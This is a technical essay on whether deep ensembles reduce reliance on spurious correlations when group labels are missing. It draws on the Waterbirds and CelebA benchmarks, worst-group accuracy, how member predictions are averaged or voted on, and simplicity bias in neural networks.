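# Deep ensembles as a baseline against spurious correlations when the spurious attribute is not labelled

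## Shortcuts, groups and missing labels

A spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the label that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Most photographs of ducks contain water, so a classifier can do well on duck photographs by detecting water, but it will misclassify a duck in a meadow. Methods that correct this fault usually need someone to annotate the property (water or no water) for at least some of the images. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several neural networks trained separately on the same data, needs no such annotation. It is therefore a natural baseline that more elaborate methods that also work without annotations ought to beat.

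### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the image dataset usually used as a test case. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean and lake) and land scenes (two kinds of forest) from another. The classifier has to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background.

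Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how bad the prediction is for image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Every image counts equally. The rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird" greatly lowers this objective, because it is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images without using the bird. The other 240 images still add to the loss, but a large network can memorize them one by one while learning little about birds in general.

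Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, reproduced this in a toy problem. They gave a linear classifier one input that always matched the label apart from a little noise, another that matched it only most of the time but had a larger scale, and 1,200 inputs of pure noise. The first input alone could separate the classes almost perfectly, but under standard training the classifier relied mainly on the second and used the noise inputs to memorize the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues' results with real networks fit this account. After training to convergence, their networks correctly classified every Waterbirds training image, exceptions included, but only 60.0% of new images from the group with the lowest accuracy.

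Some vocabulary makes this easier to state. The background is the *spurious attribute*: a property that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The shape of the bird is a *core feature*, one that predicts the label in every setting of interest. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that predicts the label from a spurious attribute. A *group* is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups, and the two in which bird and background clash are its *minority groups*. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy of a classifier $f$ on the group where it does worst:

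$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\big)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the same quantity as an error, with a maximum in place of the minimum.

The table below shows the group sizes from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) next to the test accuracies of standard training from Liu and colleagues' conference slides. The lower half covers CelebA, a second dataset discussed below.

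| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 95.1% |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 99.3% |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 89.1% |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 47.2% |

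The network's average accuracy on Waterbirds is 97.3%. By convention, this average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it estimates accuracy on data with the same group proportions. With equal weights for the four groups, it would be 85.4%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so even if the network got every one of them wrong, the conventional average would still be about 96.5%.

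The networks that scored 60.0% on their worst group also averaged 97.3%, so two sets of networks had the same average accuracy despite differing by more than twelve points on the worst group. Much of the spread in worst-group accuracy comes from training choices. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, while the average was still 93.8%. Izmailov and colleagues, who did not tune for the worst group, report 68.9% for standard training. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with standard training by trying 50 settings and keeping the one that did best on the worst group of a held-out set. Because worst-group accuracy for standard training on Waterbirds varies this much, a gain of a few points from an ensemble is meaningful only when compared with single networks trained the same way.

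### Hair colour in CelebA

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. Sagawa and colleagues turned it into a test in which a model predicts hair colour (blond or not) and gender is the spurious attribute. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

The shortcut works differently here, because gender is strong evidence for only one of the labels. Just 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so a male face strongly suggests "not blond", but only 24% of the women are blond, so predicting "blond" for every woman would usually be wrong. Blond hair is also uncommon overall, at 15% of the images, and a classifier that has learned to predict "not blond" in unclear cases will miss blond people of either gender. The 47.2% on blond men reflects both effects. The 42-point gap between blond men and blond women is a fairer measure of the effect of gender, since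 the label is the same in both groups, though it still assumes that the photographs of the men are no harder in other ways.

Waterbirds and CelebA are still the default benchmarks. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists both among four "widely used benchmarks". Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) complain in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* that both are rather easy in one respect, because they have two classes, four groups and a spurious attribute that networks learn very early in training. On their SpuCoSun dataset, which has four classes and sixteen groups, standard training reached 96.0% average accuracy but 29.3% on the worst group.

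### Who has the group labels

Group labels record the spurious attribute, and so the group, of each example. A developer normally has a training set and a smaller, held-out validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. How much a method can do depends heavily on which of these sets have group labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat the availability of attributes in each set as a basic condition of any comparison, which gives three levels of availability.

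With group labels on both the training and validation sets, a developer can train directly for the worst group, as Group DRO does. With group labels on the validation set only, the developer has to train without them but can still check which of several trained networks performs best on the minority groups. At the third level, neither set has group labels. Recent papers sort their results tables this way but do not always place a method at the same level. Last-layer retraining, which refits a network's final layer on selected data, commonly uses the validation set's group labels to do so. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists it under validation labels only, while *SAGE* (2026) lists it with the methods that have labels on both sets.

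The middle level gives methods more help than it appears to. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings for seven methods, including standard training, by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy. Worst-group test accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by between 10.4 and 24.4 points depending on the method, and by 15.6 points for standard training. They concluded that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. Selecting by worst-class accuracy is a partial substitute that requires only class labels, and Yang and colleagues found that it works surprisingly well.

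In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so half of the images are from minority groups, against 5% in training. Even average accuracy on that set therefore penalizes a model that relies on the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues disclosed this and warned that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set, which is what a developer would ordinarily have. A deep ensemble belongs to the third level only if whoever trained its members also chose their settings without group labels.

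### Why the labels are missing

Papers most often attribute missing group labels to the cost of annotation. Liu and colleagues point out that in a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, where the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity, an annotator has to mark every identity that each comment mentions. An organisation may also be unwilling or forbidden to record the attribute. Several standard benchmarks use gender, race or religion as the spurious attribute, and people are reluctant to have such information recorded about them.

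The harder case is a shortcut that nobody has noticed. One task on CXR-14, a large set of chest X-rays, is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that most of the positive images show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Networks trained on these data use the drain as a shortcut and do much worse on patients without one, who are the patients who still need a diagnosis. No one could have asked for drain labels before someone noticed the drains in the images. According to Izmailov and colleagues, the labels still cover only the sick patients in the validation and test sets, and the group sizes in the training set are unknown.

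Software can sometimes recover the groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes group labels as "rarely available in practice" and tests SpRAy, a tool that looks for clusters in heatmaps of the image regions that a network uses to make its predictions. For CelebA hair colour, the tool produced no reliable groups. On other datasets it produced some, but its accuracy on minority groups was often poor and fell as low as 20%. Correction methods usually did worse with its labels than with the true ones.

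### Two kinds of test

A shortcut does no harm when the test data resemble the training data. Researchers who study robustness change the test data in one of two ways, and results from one do not transfer to the other.

Test data can differ from training data by containing the same groups in different proportions. Waterbirds on land might be 1% of the training images and 25% of the test images, but the network has seen a few of them. Worst-group accuracy is the natural measure here because accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the accuracies on each, and so can't be lower than the lowest of them. A classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% should get at least 72.6% right on every possible mixture, provided that the kind of images within each group doesn't change.

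The other way is to test on kinds of input that the training set did not contain. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) does this by grouping the classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into broader ones and putting different subclasses in the training and test sets. Similarly, one could train a network on some breeds of dog and test whether it recognizes other breeds as dogs. Joshi and colleagues give the example of training on real photographs and testing on cartoons. High worst-group accuracy on the original groups does not guarantee high accuracy on these new inputs. Santurkar and colleagues call their setting "subpopulation shift", but Yang and colleagues use the same phrase for a wider family of shifts that includes changed proportions. Both kinds of test are out-of-distribution, meaning that the test data come from a different source or mix than the training data.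 In-distribution test data are drawn in the same way as the training data.

A version of Waterbirds in which every training bird stands on its matching background falls between the two. Its training images include waterbirds and forests, but no waterbirds in forests. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% on the usual version and 46.4% on this one. The 5% of training birds on mismatched backgrounds in the usual version therefore seem to help a good deal.

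### The deep ensemble

Deep ensembles came from research on uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) wanted networks whose stated confidence matches how often they are right, and which become less confident on inputs unlike their training data. The established approach was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over weights and is slow and awkward to train. They proposed instead to train $M$ ordinary networks, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the data, and to average the predicted probabilities. They recommended $M=5$. Each network trains on the whole dataset; giving each one its own random resample, as is standard with other kinds of model, made the results worse. They acknowledged that people already used ensembles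 of networks to raise accuracy in competitions, and claimed the use for uncertainty as new. Their method does not use groups or spurious attributes, so it runs unchanged when group labels are missing.

Some papers on language processing use the word "ensemble" for a different method, which requires the researcher to know the bias in advance. For instance, the researcher may know that sentences containing "never" or "nobody" tend to carry the label "contradiction". The researcher builds a small model that predicts from this bias alone and trains the main model jointly with it, so that the main model gains little by repeating what the small one already gets right. Only the main model runs at test time. Results from this method are not evidence about deep ensembles.

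## How the predictions are averaged and which errors this removes

A deep ensemble can correct a mistake that only some training runs make, but not one that every run makes. When most runs get an example wrong but a few get it right, combining their predictions usually produces the wrong answer, so accuracy on a minority group can fall below that of a single network.

### The algorithm

The $M$ networks of a deep ensemble, its members, share one architecture and one training set. Each has its own seed, the number that fixes all the random choices of a training run, including any random crops or flips of the images. For a new input $x$, each member $m$ outputs a probability for every class $c$. The ensemble's prediction is the class with the largest mean probability:

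$$\bar p(c\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(c\mid x),\qquad \hat y(x)=\arg\max_c\ \bar p(c\mid x)$$

The ensemble averages its members' predictions with equal weight. Each network should be trained with a loss that is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the true ones. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has this property. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

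Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest that random resampling can hurt because a resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. On Waterbirds, each member would train on about 35 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Training every member on the full dataset avoids this loss, but then the members can differ only through their seeds.

### Probabilities, logits and votes

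Deep ensembles typically average their members' probabilities, as Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*. Ensembles of simpler models, such as decision trees, often take a majority vote instead. Deep ensembles can also average the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference between the two logits matters, and it equals the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

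Suppose three members classify a photograph of a waterbird on land. Two give "waterbird" a probability of 0.80, and the third, which relies on the background, gives it 0.001.

| What is combined | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | waterbird | waterbird | landbird | 2 to 1 | waterbird |
| Probabilities of "waterbird" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.53 | waterbird |
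| Log odds of "waterbird" | 1.39 | 1.39 | −6.91 | −1.38 (probability 0.20) | landbird |

The vote does not depend on how confident each member is. The probability average does, but a probability can't go below zero, so no single member can lower the mean by more than $1/M$. Logits have no such limit, and here the third member outweighs the other two together. If the first two members had given 0.70 instead of 0.80, the mean probability would have been 0.47, so the third member would have decided that result as well, and only the vote would still have been "waterbird".

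Averaging logits ranks the classes in the same order as taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities (multiplying them and taking the $M$-th root). *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) gives the short proof. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every class, so averaging log probabilities instead of logits shifts all the class scores equally. A factor close to zero makes the whole product small, so one member that is very confident against a class can almost rule it out.

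Averaging logits instead of probabilities rarely changes accuracy much on ordinary benchmarks. In *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues compared the two on three image datasets and found about the same accuracy but higher confidence with logits. For five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaging logits raised average confidence from 89.4% to 96.2%. It also raised the calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 3.0% to 7.4%. They recommend averaging probabilities when it is important to tell correct predictions from false ones, though logit averaging helped when the ensemble members were underconfident.

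Averaging logits is sometimes more accurate than averaging probabilities. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined networks that take different kinds of input, and averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Rescaling the members' confidence before averaging closed part of the gap. In *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data*, Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham found no significant difference in accuracy on balanced data. On data with many rare classes, they found that averaging logits was more accurate when the training loss also corrected for the imbalance. It is unclear whether this gain would carry over to minority groups. Waterbirds on land are rare in the training set, but waterbirds as a class make up 23% of it, so a correction for rare classes addresses a different problem.

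Averaging probabilities seems the better default for a baseline against shortcuts, because it limits how much one confidently wrong member can change the ensemble's prediction. It also limits the influence of a confidently correct member, so the ensemble will sometimes miss a correct answer.

### What it costs and what the cheaper variants save

The compute needed for training and prediction grows in proportion to $M$, as does storage, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports measurements for ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10. One network had 11.17 million weights and took 15 minutes to train and evaluate, while an ensemble of four had 44.71 million weights and took 75 minutes.

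The members can train at the same time on separate machines, so an ensemble need not take longer to train than a single network. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) describes an ensemble of eight TabICLv2 networks, which make predictions from tables of data, each trained for only 27.5% of the usual number of steps. Training them in parallel took about 0.37 times as long as training the official model, and on classification the ensemble scored within the official model's margin of error. The total number of steps was still 2.2 times the usual one, and every prediction required all eight networks. A developer could instead use the extra computation to train one larger network, which in some cases does as well.

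Several methods save part of the cost:

| Method | Training | Networks run per prediction | Networks stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $M$ runs | $M$ | $M$ |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 run | $M$ | $M$ |
| Weight averaging | usually several runs from a shared start | 1 | 1 |
| Distillation | $M$ runs, then one more | 1 | 1 |

*Snapshot Ensembles* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced the snapshot ensemble, which consists of copies of one network saved at several points in a single training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, falls until the network settles, then jumps to move the network to different weights. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that early snapshots differ from one another but are less accurate, while late ones are accurate but make similar predictions. Since all the snapshots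 come from the same starting weights, a shortcut learned early in the run could easily persist through every one.

Weight averaging takes the mean of the networks' weights, so there is only one network to store and run. It generally fails for networks with unrelated random starting weights, because a hidden unit that detects beaks in one network may be in the same position as a unit that detects something else in another. Developers therefore use it on networks that share a pretrained starting point, or on a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied the pretrained and fine-tuned pair and found that here too, the fine-tuned network was far too confident on unfamiliar images and dominated the average. Fine-tuning it with methods that restrain confidence raised accuracy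 by about 1.9 points on average across five variants of ImageNet.

Distillation trains one new network to reproduce the ensemble's predictions, including its mistakes. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) applied it to fine-tuned versions of a small language model. The distilled model was slightly more accurate than a uniform average of the fine-tuned models and needed only one pass per prediction, but the extra training stage roughly doubled the amount of optimization needed compared with merging the models directly.

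BatchEnsemble members share most of their weights. In the ResNet-18 comparison, four members needed only 11.22 million weights in total, but training still took an hour and one minute because every member had to be trained on all the data.

### What a vote does to one group

The effect on a group's accuracy is easiest to work out for a majority vote with two classes. For fixed training data, a network trained with a fresh seed classifies a test input $x$ correctly with probability $q(x)$. The average accuracy of single networks on a group is then the mean of $q$ over the group's examples.

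Members of an ensemble often fail on the same images, so it may seem wrong to treat them as independent. But with the training data and the input held constant, only the seeds differ, and the developer picks those independently. The members fail together across a test set because some images have a low $q$ for every member. For any one image, the number of correct votes follows a binomial distribution, and for odd $M$ the chance that the majority is right is

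$$V_M(q)=\sum_{k>M/2}\binom{M}{k}\,q^{k}(1-q)^{M-k}$$

With nine members, a $q$ of 0.6 becomes 0.73 and a $q$ of 0.3 becomes 0.10. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from the eighteenth century: when each juror is right more often than not, adding jurors makes the majority more reliable. Below one half it works in reverse. As $M$ grows, $V_M(q)$ tends to 1 for every example with $q$ above one half and to 0 for every example below it, so the accuracy on a group $g$ tends to the share of its examples on which most seeds succeed:

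$$\text{accuracy}_M(g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in g}\big[V_M(q(x))\big]\ \longrightarrow\ \Pr\big(q(x)>\tfrac12\mid x\in g\big)$$

(Examples with $q$ at exactly one half stay a coin toss.)

Average accuracy alone therefore can't tell a developer whether ensembling will help. The table shows three groups on which single networks all average 30%.

| Members | Every example has $q=0.3$ | Half have $q=0.6$, half have $q=0$ | 30% have $q=1$, the rest have $q=0$ |
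|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 34% | 30% |
| 9 | 10% | 37% | 30% |
| 25 | 2% | 42% | 30% |
| Very many | 0% | 50% | 30% |

In the group where every example has a $q$ of 0.3, each new network has some chance of classifying a given image correctly, but most networks follow the shortcut, so the vote is almost certainly wrong. In the middle group, the bird might be clear enough in half of the images for most networks to use it, while every network uses the background in the other half and gets those images wrong. Voting improves accuracy on the clear images and can't reduce it on the others, which every network already gets wrong. In the last group, the seed doesn't affect the predictions, so adding members doesn't help.

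The average accuracy $a$ of single networks on a group limits how much a large vote can change the accuracy on that group. The vote gets an example right only if at least half the networks do, so it can't get more than $2a$ of the group right. The same reasoning applied to errors shows that it can't get less than $2a-1$ right. Standard training got 47.2% of blond men in CelebA right. If that were the average over seeds, a very large vote could in principle score anywhere from 0% to about 94%. For waterbirds on land, at 72.6%, the range would be about 45% to 100%. Real groups are unlikely to be near these limits, but measuring where they fall requires several training runs and some examples with group labels.

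The lower limit restates a known result, that the error of a majority vote can be up to twice that of its average member. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, looked for a condition that excludes such cases. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a test example. They call an ensemble *competent* if, for every $t$ between 0 and one half,

$$\Pr\big(W\in[t,\tfrac12)\big)\ \ge\ \Pr\big(W\in[\tfrac12,1-t]\big)$$

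With $t=0.3$, for instance, examples on which 30% to 50% of members are wrong must be at least as common as examples on which 50% to 70% are wrong. Theisen and colleagues prove that a competent ensemble is never less accurate than its average member. The condition held on every task they checked, with data ranging from images to film reviews.

This result concerns average accuracy, and a test set can be competent as a whole even if a minority group within it is not. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test images come from a minority group and have a $q$ of 0.3. Of the 950 majority images, 100 have a $q$ of 0.65 and 850 have a $q$ of 1. The condition holds because the 100 images with a $q$ of 0.65 outnumber the 50 with a $q$ of 0.3. With nine votes, overall accuracy rises from 93.0% to 93.8%, while accuracy on the minority group falls from 30% to 10%. A developer without group labels would see the overall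 improvement but not the minority group's decline.

Members can disagree often without the vote helping. Theisen and colleagues show that a competent ensemble gains most when its members disagree often relative to their average error. In the table above, two members disagree on 42% of the examples in the group where every $q$ is 0.3, and on only 24% in the group split between 0.6 and 0. Only the first group loses accuracy from voting, because the ensemble isn't competent on it. Theisen and colleagues also found that ensembles gain less when each member can fit its training data perfectly, as the Waterbirds networks trained to convergence did.

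Schweighofer and colleagues tested whether differences between members explain why some groups gain more than others. They used networks to tell T-shirts from shirts in pictures. Each input in one group contained the same picture twice, while each input in the other contained two different pictures of the same kind of garment, so members could differ in which picture they relied on. Adding members improved predictions for the group with two different pictures and made no significant difference to the other. In a second experiment, they blended the extra picture with random noise, and the gap between the groups grew as the picture became clearer. However, the extra picture was always a valid clue to the label, so members that relied on different pictures could both be right. If the second clue is a misleading background, differences between members can also mean more wrong votes.

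Averaging probabilities works almost the same way as voting. In a very large ensemble with two classes, an example is classified correctly if the correct class's mean probability across seeds is above one half. When the members are all close to certain, this mean is close to the share of correct votes, so the two rules agree. They can disagree when wrong members are more confident than right ones. For example, if 60% of seeds give the correct class a probability of 0.7 and the other 40% give it 0.1, the majority vote is correct, but the mean is 0.46, so averaging picks the wrong class.

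### Why a mistake shared by all members stays

For squared error there is an exact account of what averaging removes, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, made the basis of their work on ensembles. Let $f_m$ be the output of member $m$ on some input, $\bar f$ the mean of the outputs and $y$ the target. Write each member's error as $f_m-y=(\bar f-y)+(f_m-\bar f)$, square it and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from a mean add up to zero, which leaves

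$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_{m}(f_m-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_{m}(f_m-\bar f)^2$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread. In the example with the waterbird on land, the members gave the correct class probabilities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.001, and the target is 1. Their average error is 0.359 and their spread is 0.142, so the ensemble's error is 0.217. If all three had relied on the background and given 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, their average error would be 0.812 and their spread 0.002, so the ensemble's error would be 0.810. Averaging helps little in this second case because the members make nearly the same error, and Krogh and Vedelsby remark that even a million identical networks contain no more information than one.

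More members don't solve this. Let $b$ be the mean error over all possible seeds for a given input, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the output from seed to seed. The expected squared error of an ensemble is then

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

Increasing $M$ shrinks the second term but does not change $b^2$. A shortcut that every run learns is part of $b$, and so is the effect of any accident of the training data. For example, if the 56 waterbirds on land happen to include few gulls, every member trains on those same few gulls, and averaging over seeds cannot correct the resulting error.

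Making the members differ more does not always reduce the ensemble's error. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on a simple curve, withholding a different 40 of the 200 examples from each network to make them differ. The ensemble's error was no lower than when every network trained on all 200. Withholding data tends to make each member worse, which can cancel the benefit of a larger spread. In other set-ups they saw improvements or losses, with no clear way to predict which.

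In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out that this form of the identity applies only to squared error with an ordinary mean, although people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. They derive a matching identity for cross-entropy that uses the geometric mean instead. The plain error rate, which counts each prediction as right or wrong, cannot be split this way, and the effect of disagreement on it depends on the labels.

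This explains how a vote can lose accuracy on a group even though averaging never increases squared error. In the group where every example has a $q$ of 0.3, suppose each member is completely certain, giving the correct class a probability of either 1 or 0. The expected squared error falls from 0.70 for one network to 0.51 for nine, because the ensemble is less certain of its wrong answers, but accuracy also falls, from 30% to 10%. A lower average loss on a minority group is therefore no evidence that the ensemble classifies more of the group correctly.

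### Two classes and more than two

With two classes, averaging can't correct an example that every member gets wrong. Each member gives the correct class a probability below one half, so the mean is also below one half. The same holds for votes, averaged logits and unequal weights, as long as no weight is negative. The accuracy of a two-class ensemble on a group therefore can't exceed the share of examples that at least one member gets right.

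That ceiling is often far above the ensemble's accuracy. In the group where every $q$ is 0.3, at least one of nine members is right on 96% of the examples, but the vote is right on only 10%. Weighting the members equally therefore loses the correct answer on most of the examples where some member has it. Picking the right member for each image would require more information.

With three or more classes, the members can be wrong in different directions and their errors can partly cancel. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with dogs, cows and camels. In training, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have spotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. Both of their imagined networks use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass:

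| | Dog | Cow | Camel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that also uses the background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | cow |
| Network that also uses the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | camel |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | dog |

Averaging the two networks' predictions gives the right class even though each network is wrong. Lin and colleagues also observed this in real image models. The average is right because the networks rely on different spurious attributes, which in this image raise the scores of different wrong classes, while the shape raises the score for "dog" in both. If both had relied on the background, the average would have been "cow".

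A vote never selects a class that no member predicted. With more than two classes, it can be correct even when most members are wrong, because the correct class only needs more votes than any other. For example, if two of five members correctly predict "dog" and the others predict "cow", "camel" and "horse", the vote is "dog". As $M$ grows, the vote becomes correct on any example whose correct class is the most common prediction across seeds, even when $q$ is below one half. This advantage disappears when a shortcut leads most members to predict the same wrong class. Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes, so all wrong votes on an example go to the same class.

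## Whether separately trained networks learn the same shortcut

Two networks trained with different seeds tend to learn the same shortcut when one predictive feature is much easier to learn than the others. When several features are about equally easy, which ones each network learns depends on chance, and the average of two networks can then be more accurate than either. Experiments on artificial data show both outcomes. Waterbirds is probably closer to the first case, because networks learn the background early and all of its features change together.

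### A preference for the easiest feature

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore harder ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using data where they controlled how hard each feature was. Each example has 50 numbers and one of two labels. The first number is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one cut at zero separates them. In each of the other 49, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers predicts the label perfectly.

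To find out which features a trained network uses, the researchers scrambled one set of features at a time, replacing each feature's values with random draws from the same overall distribution. This breaks the link with the label and changes nothing else. They then measured how well the network's outputs still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A drop to 0.5 means the network depends completely on the scrambled features, and no drop means it ignores them.

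They repeated the test on two more datasets. In the first, the easiest feature had five bands and the other features had seven. The second, which they called MNIST-CIFAR, consists of images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label.

| Data | Easy feature | Harder features | Score with the easy feature scrambled | Score with the harder features scrambled |
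|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | one cut | five bands | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Numbers | five bands | seven bands | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks used only the easy feature. In the image test, none of the four standard architectures used the photograph, so mixing architectures in an ensemble would not have helped either. The harder features were learnable. With the easy number removed, the same kinds of network reached 100% from the bands, and one of the image architectures reached 95.4% from the photographs alone. Adding more hard features made no difference, even with 249 hard features to one easy one.

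In these datasets the easy feature was always right, so using it did not reduce a network's accuracy. A shortcut is usually less reliable than the core feature, and Shah and colleagues tested that case too by adding noise to the easy number until it predicted only 95% of labels. Each of the other 49 numbers, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and kept the best. Test accuracy was still between 94.0% and 94.9%, and scrambling showed that the networks used only the noisy number. Accuracy on the training data was over 98%, so the networks had memorized most of the exceptions, as large networks do on Waterbirds.

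### Why a new seed does not change the choice

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, and the proof shows why the seed matters so little. In their simplified data, the easy input equals the label, +1 or −1. The harder input is 0 for every negative example and +1 or −1 with equal probability for every positive one, so it averages zero in both classes even though its absolute value determines the label. The remaining inputs are noise.

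Training starts from small random weights. Write $w_1$ for a hidden unit's weight on the easy input, $w_2$ for its weight on the harder one, $v$ for the unit's fixed output weight and $\eta$ for the step size. After $t$ steps,

$$w_1\approx\frac{t\,\eta\,v}{2},\qquad |w_2|\le\frac{2\,(1+\eta/4)^t}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $k$ the number of hidden units. The weight on the easy input grows by the same amount at each step. The weight on the harder input grows only in proportion to its current size, which is tiny, because a unit with no weight on that input gets no signal about which way to move. Training takes about $4/\eta$ steps, and over that time the bound on $w_2$ grows by a factor of at most 2.7. By then the easy input already classifies nearly everything correctly.

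The theorem holds with probability close to 1 over the random starting weights, so networks trained from different seeds have different weights but almost always the same reliance on the easy input. The same happened in experiments with larger networks. Making the starting weights ten times larger or smaller did not change this, nor did using a different optimizer, a different activation function, or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

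### Ensembles with one easy feature, and with many

An appendix to the same paper tests ensembles on two datasets where a single network reached about 75% test accuracy. In one of them, the easy feature was noise for half the examples. A classifier that uses only this feature gets the informative half right and guesses on the other half, so its accuracy is about 75%. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. Every member relied on the noisy feature and misclassified the same examples, although 49 other features each predicted the label perfectly.

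The other dataset had no easy number, only many five-band features of equal difficulty. This time the single networks scored 75% because they overfitted a small training set. Networks trained from different seeds relied on different features. Ensembles of five improved accuracy by about 15%, and ensembles of ten by about 20%.

The share of seeds that classify an example correctly, $q$, was close to 0 or 1 for most examples in the first dataset, so there was nothing for a vote to change. In the second, $q$ must have been above one half for many examples that a single network could still get wrong. Shah and colleagues suspect that ensembles help in practice by pooling several simple, noisy features such as colour and texture, not by learning complex ones such as shape. They tested ensembles only on synthetic data with small networks, so this explanation remains a conjecture for photographs.

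### Averaging many spurious features

Lin and colleagues worked out the case with many comparable features. The earlier example of the brown dog on grass, which two wrong networks jointly classify correctly, is a small instance of their model. The model has three classes, and in training every core and spurious feature matches the label. At test time, each spurious feature independently keeps its link to the label with probability $1-p$, and otherwise takes the value of a random class, including the correct one. It therefore points to each wrong class with probability $p/3$. A network's score for a class is the number of its features that point to that class.

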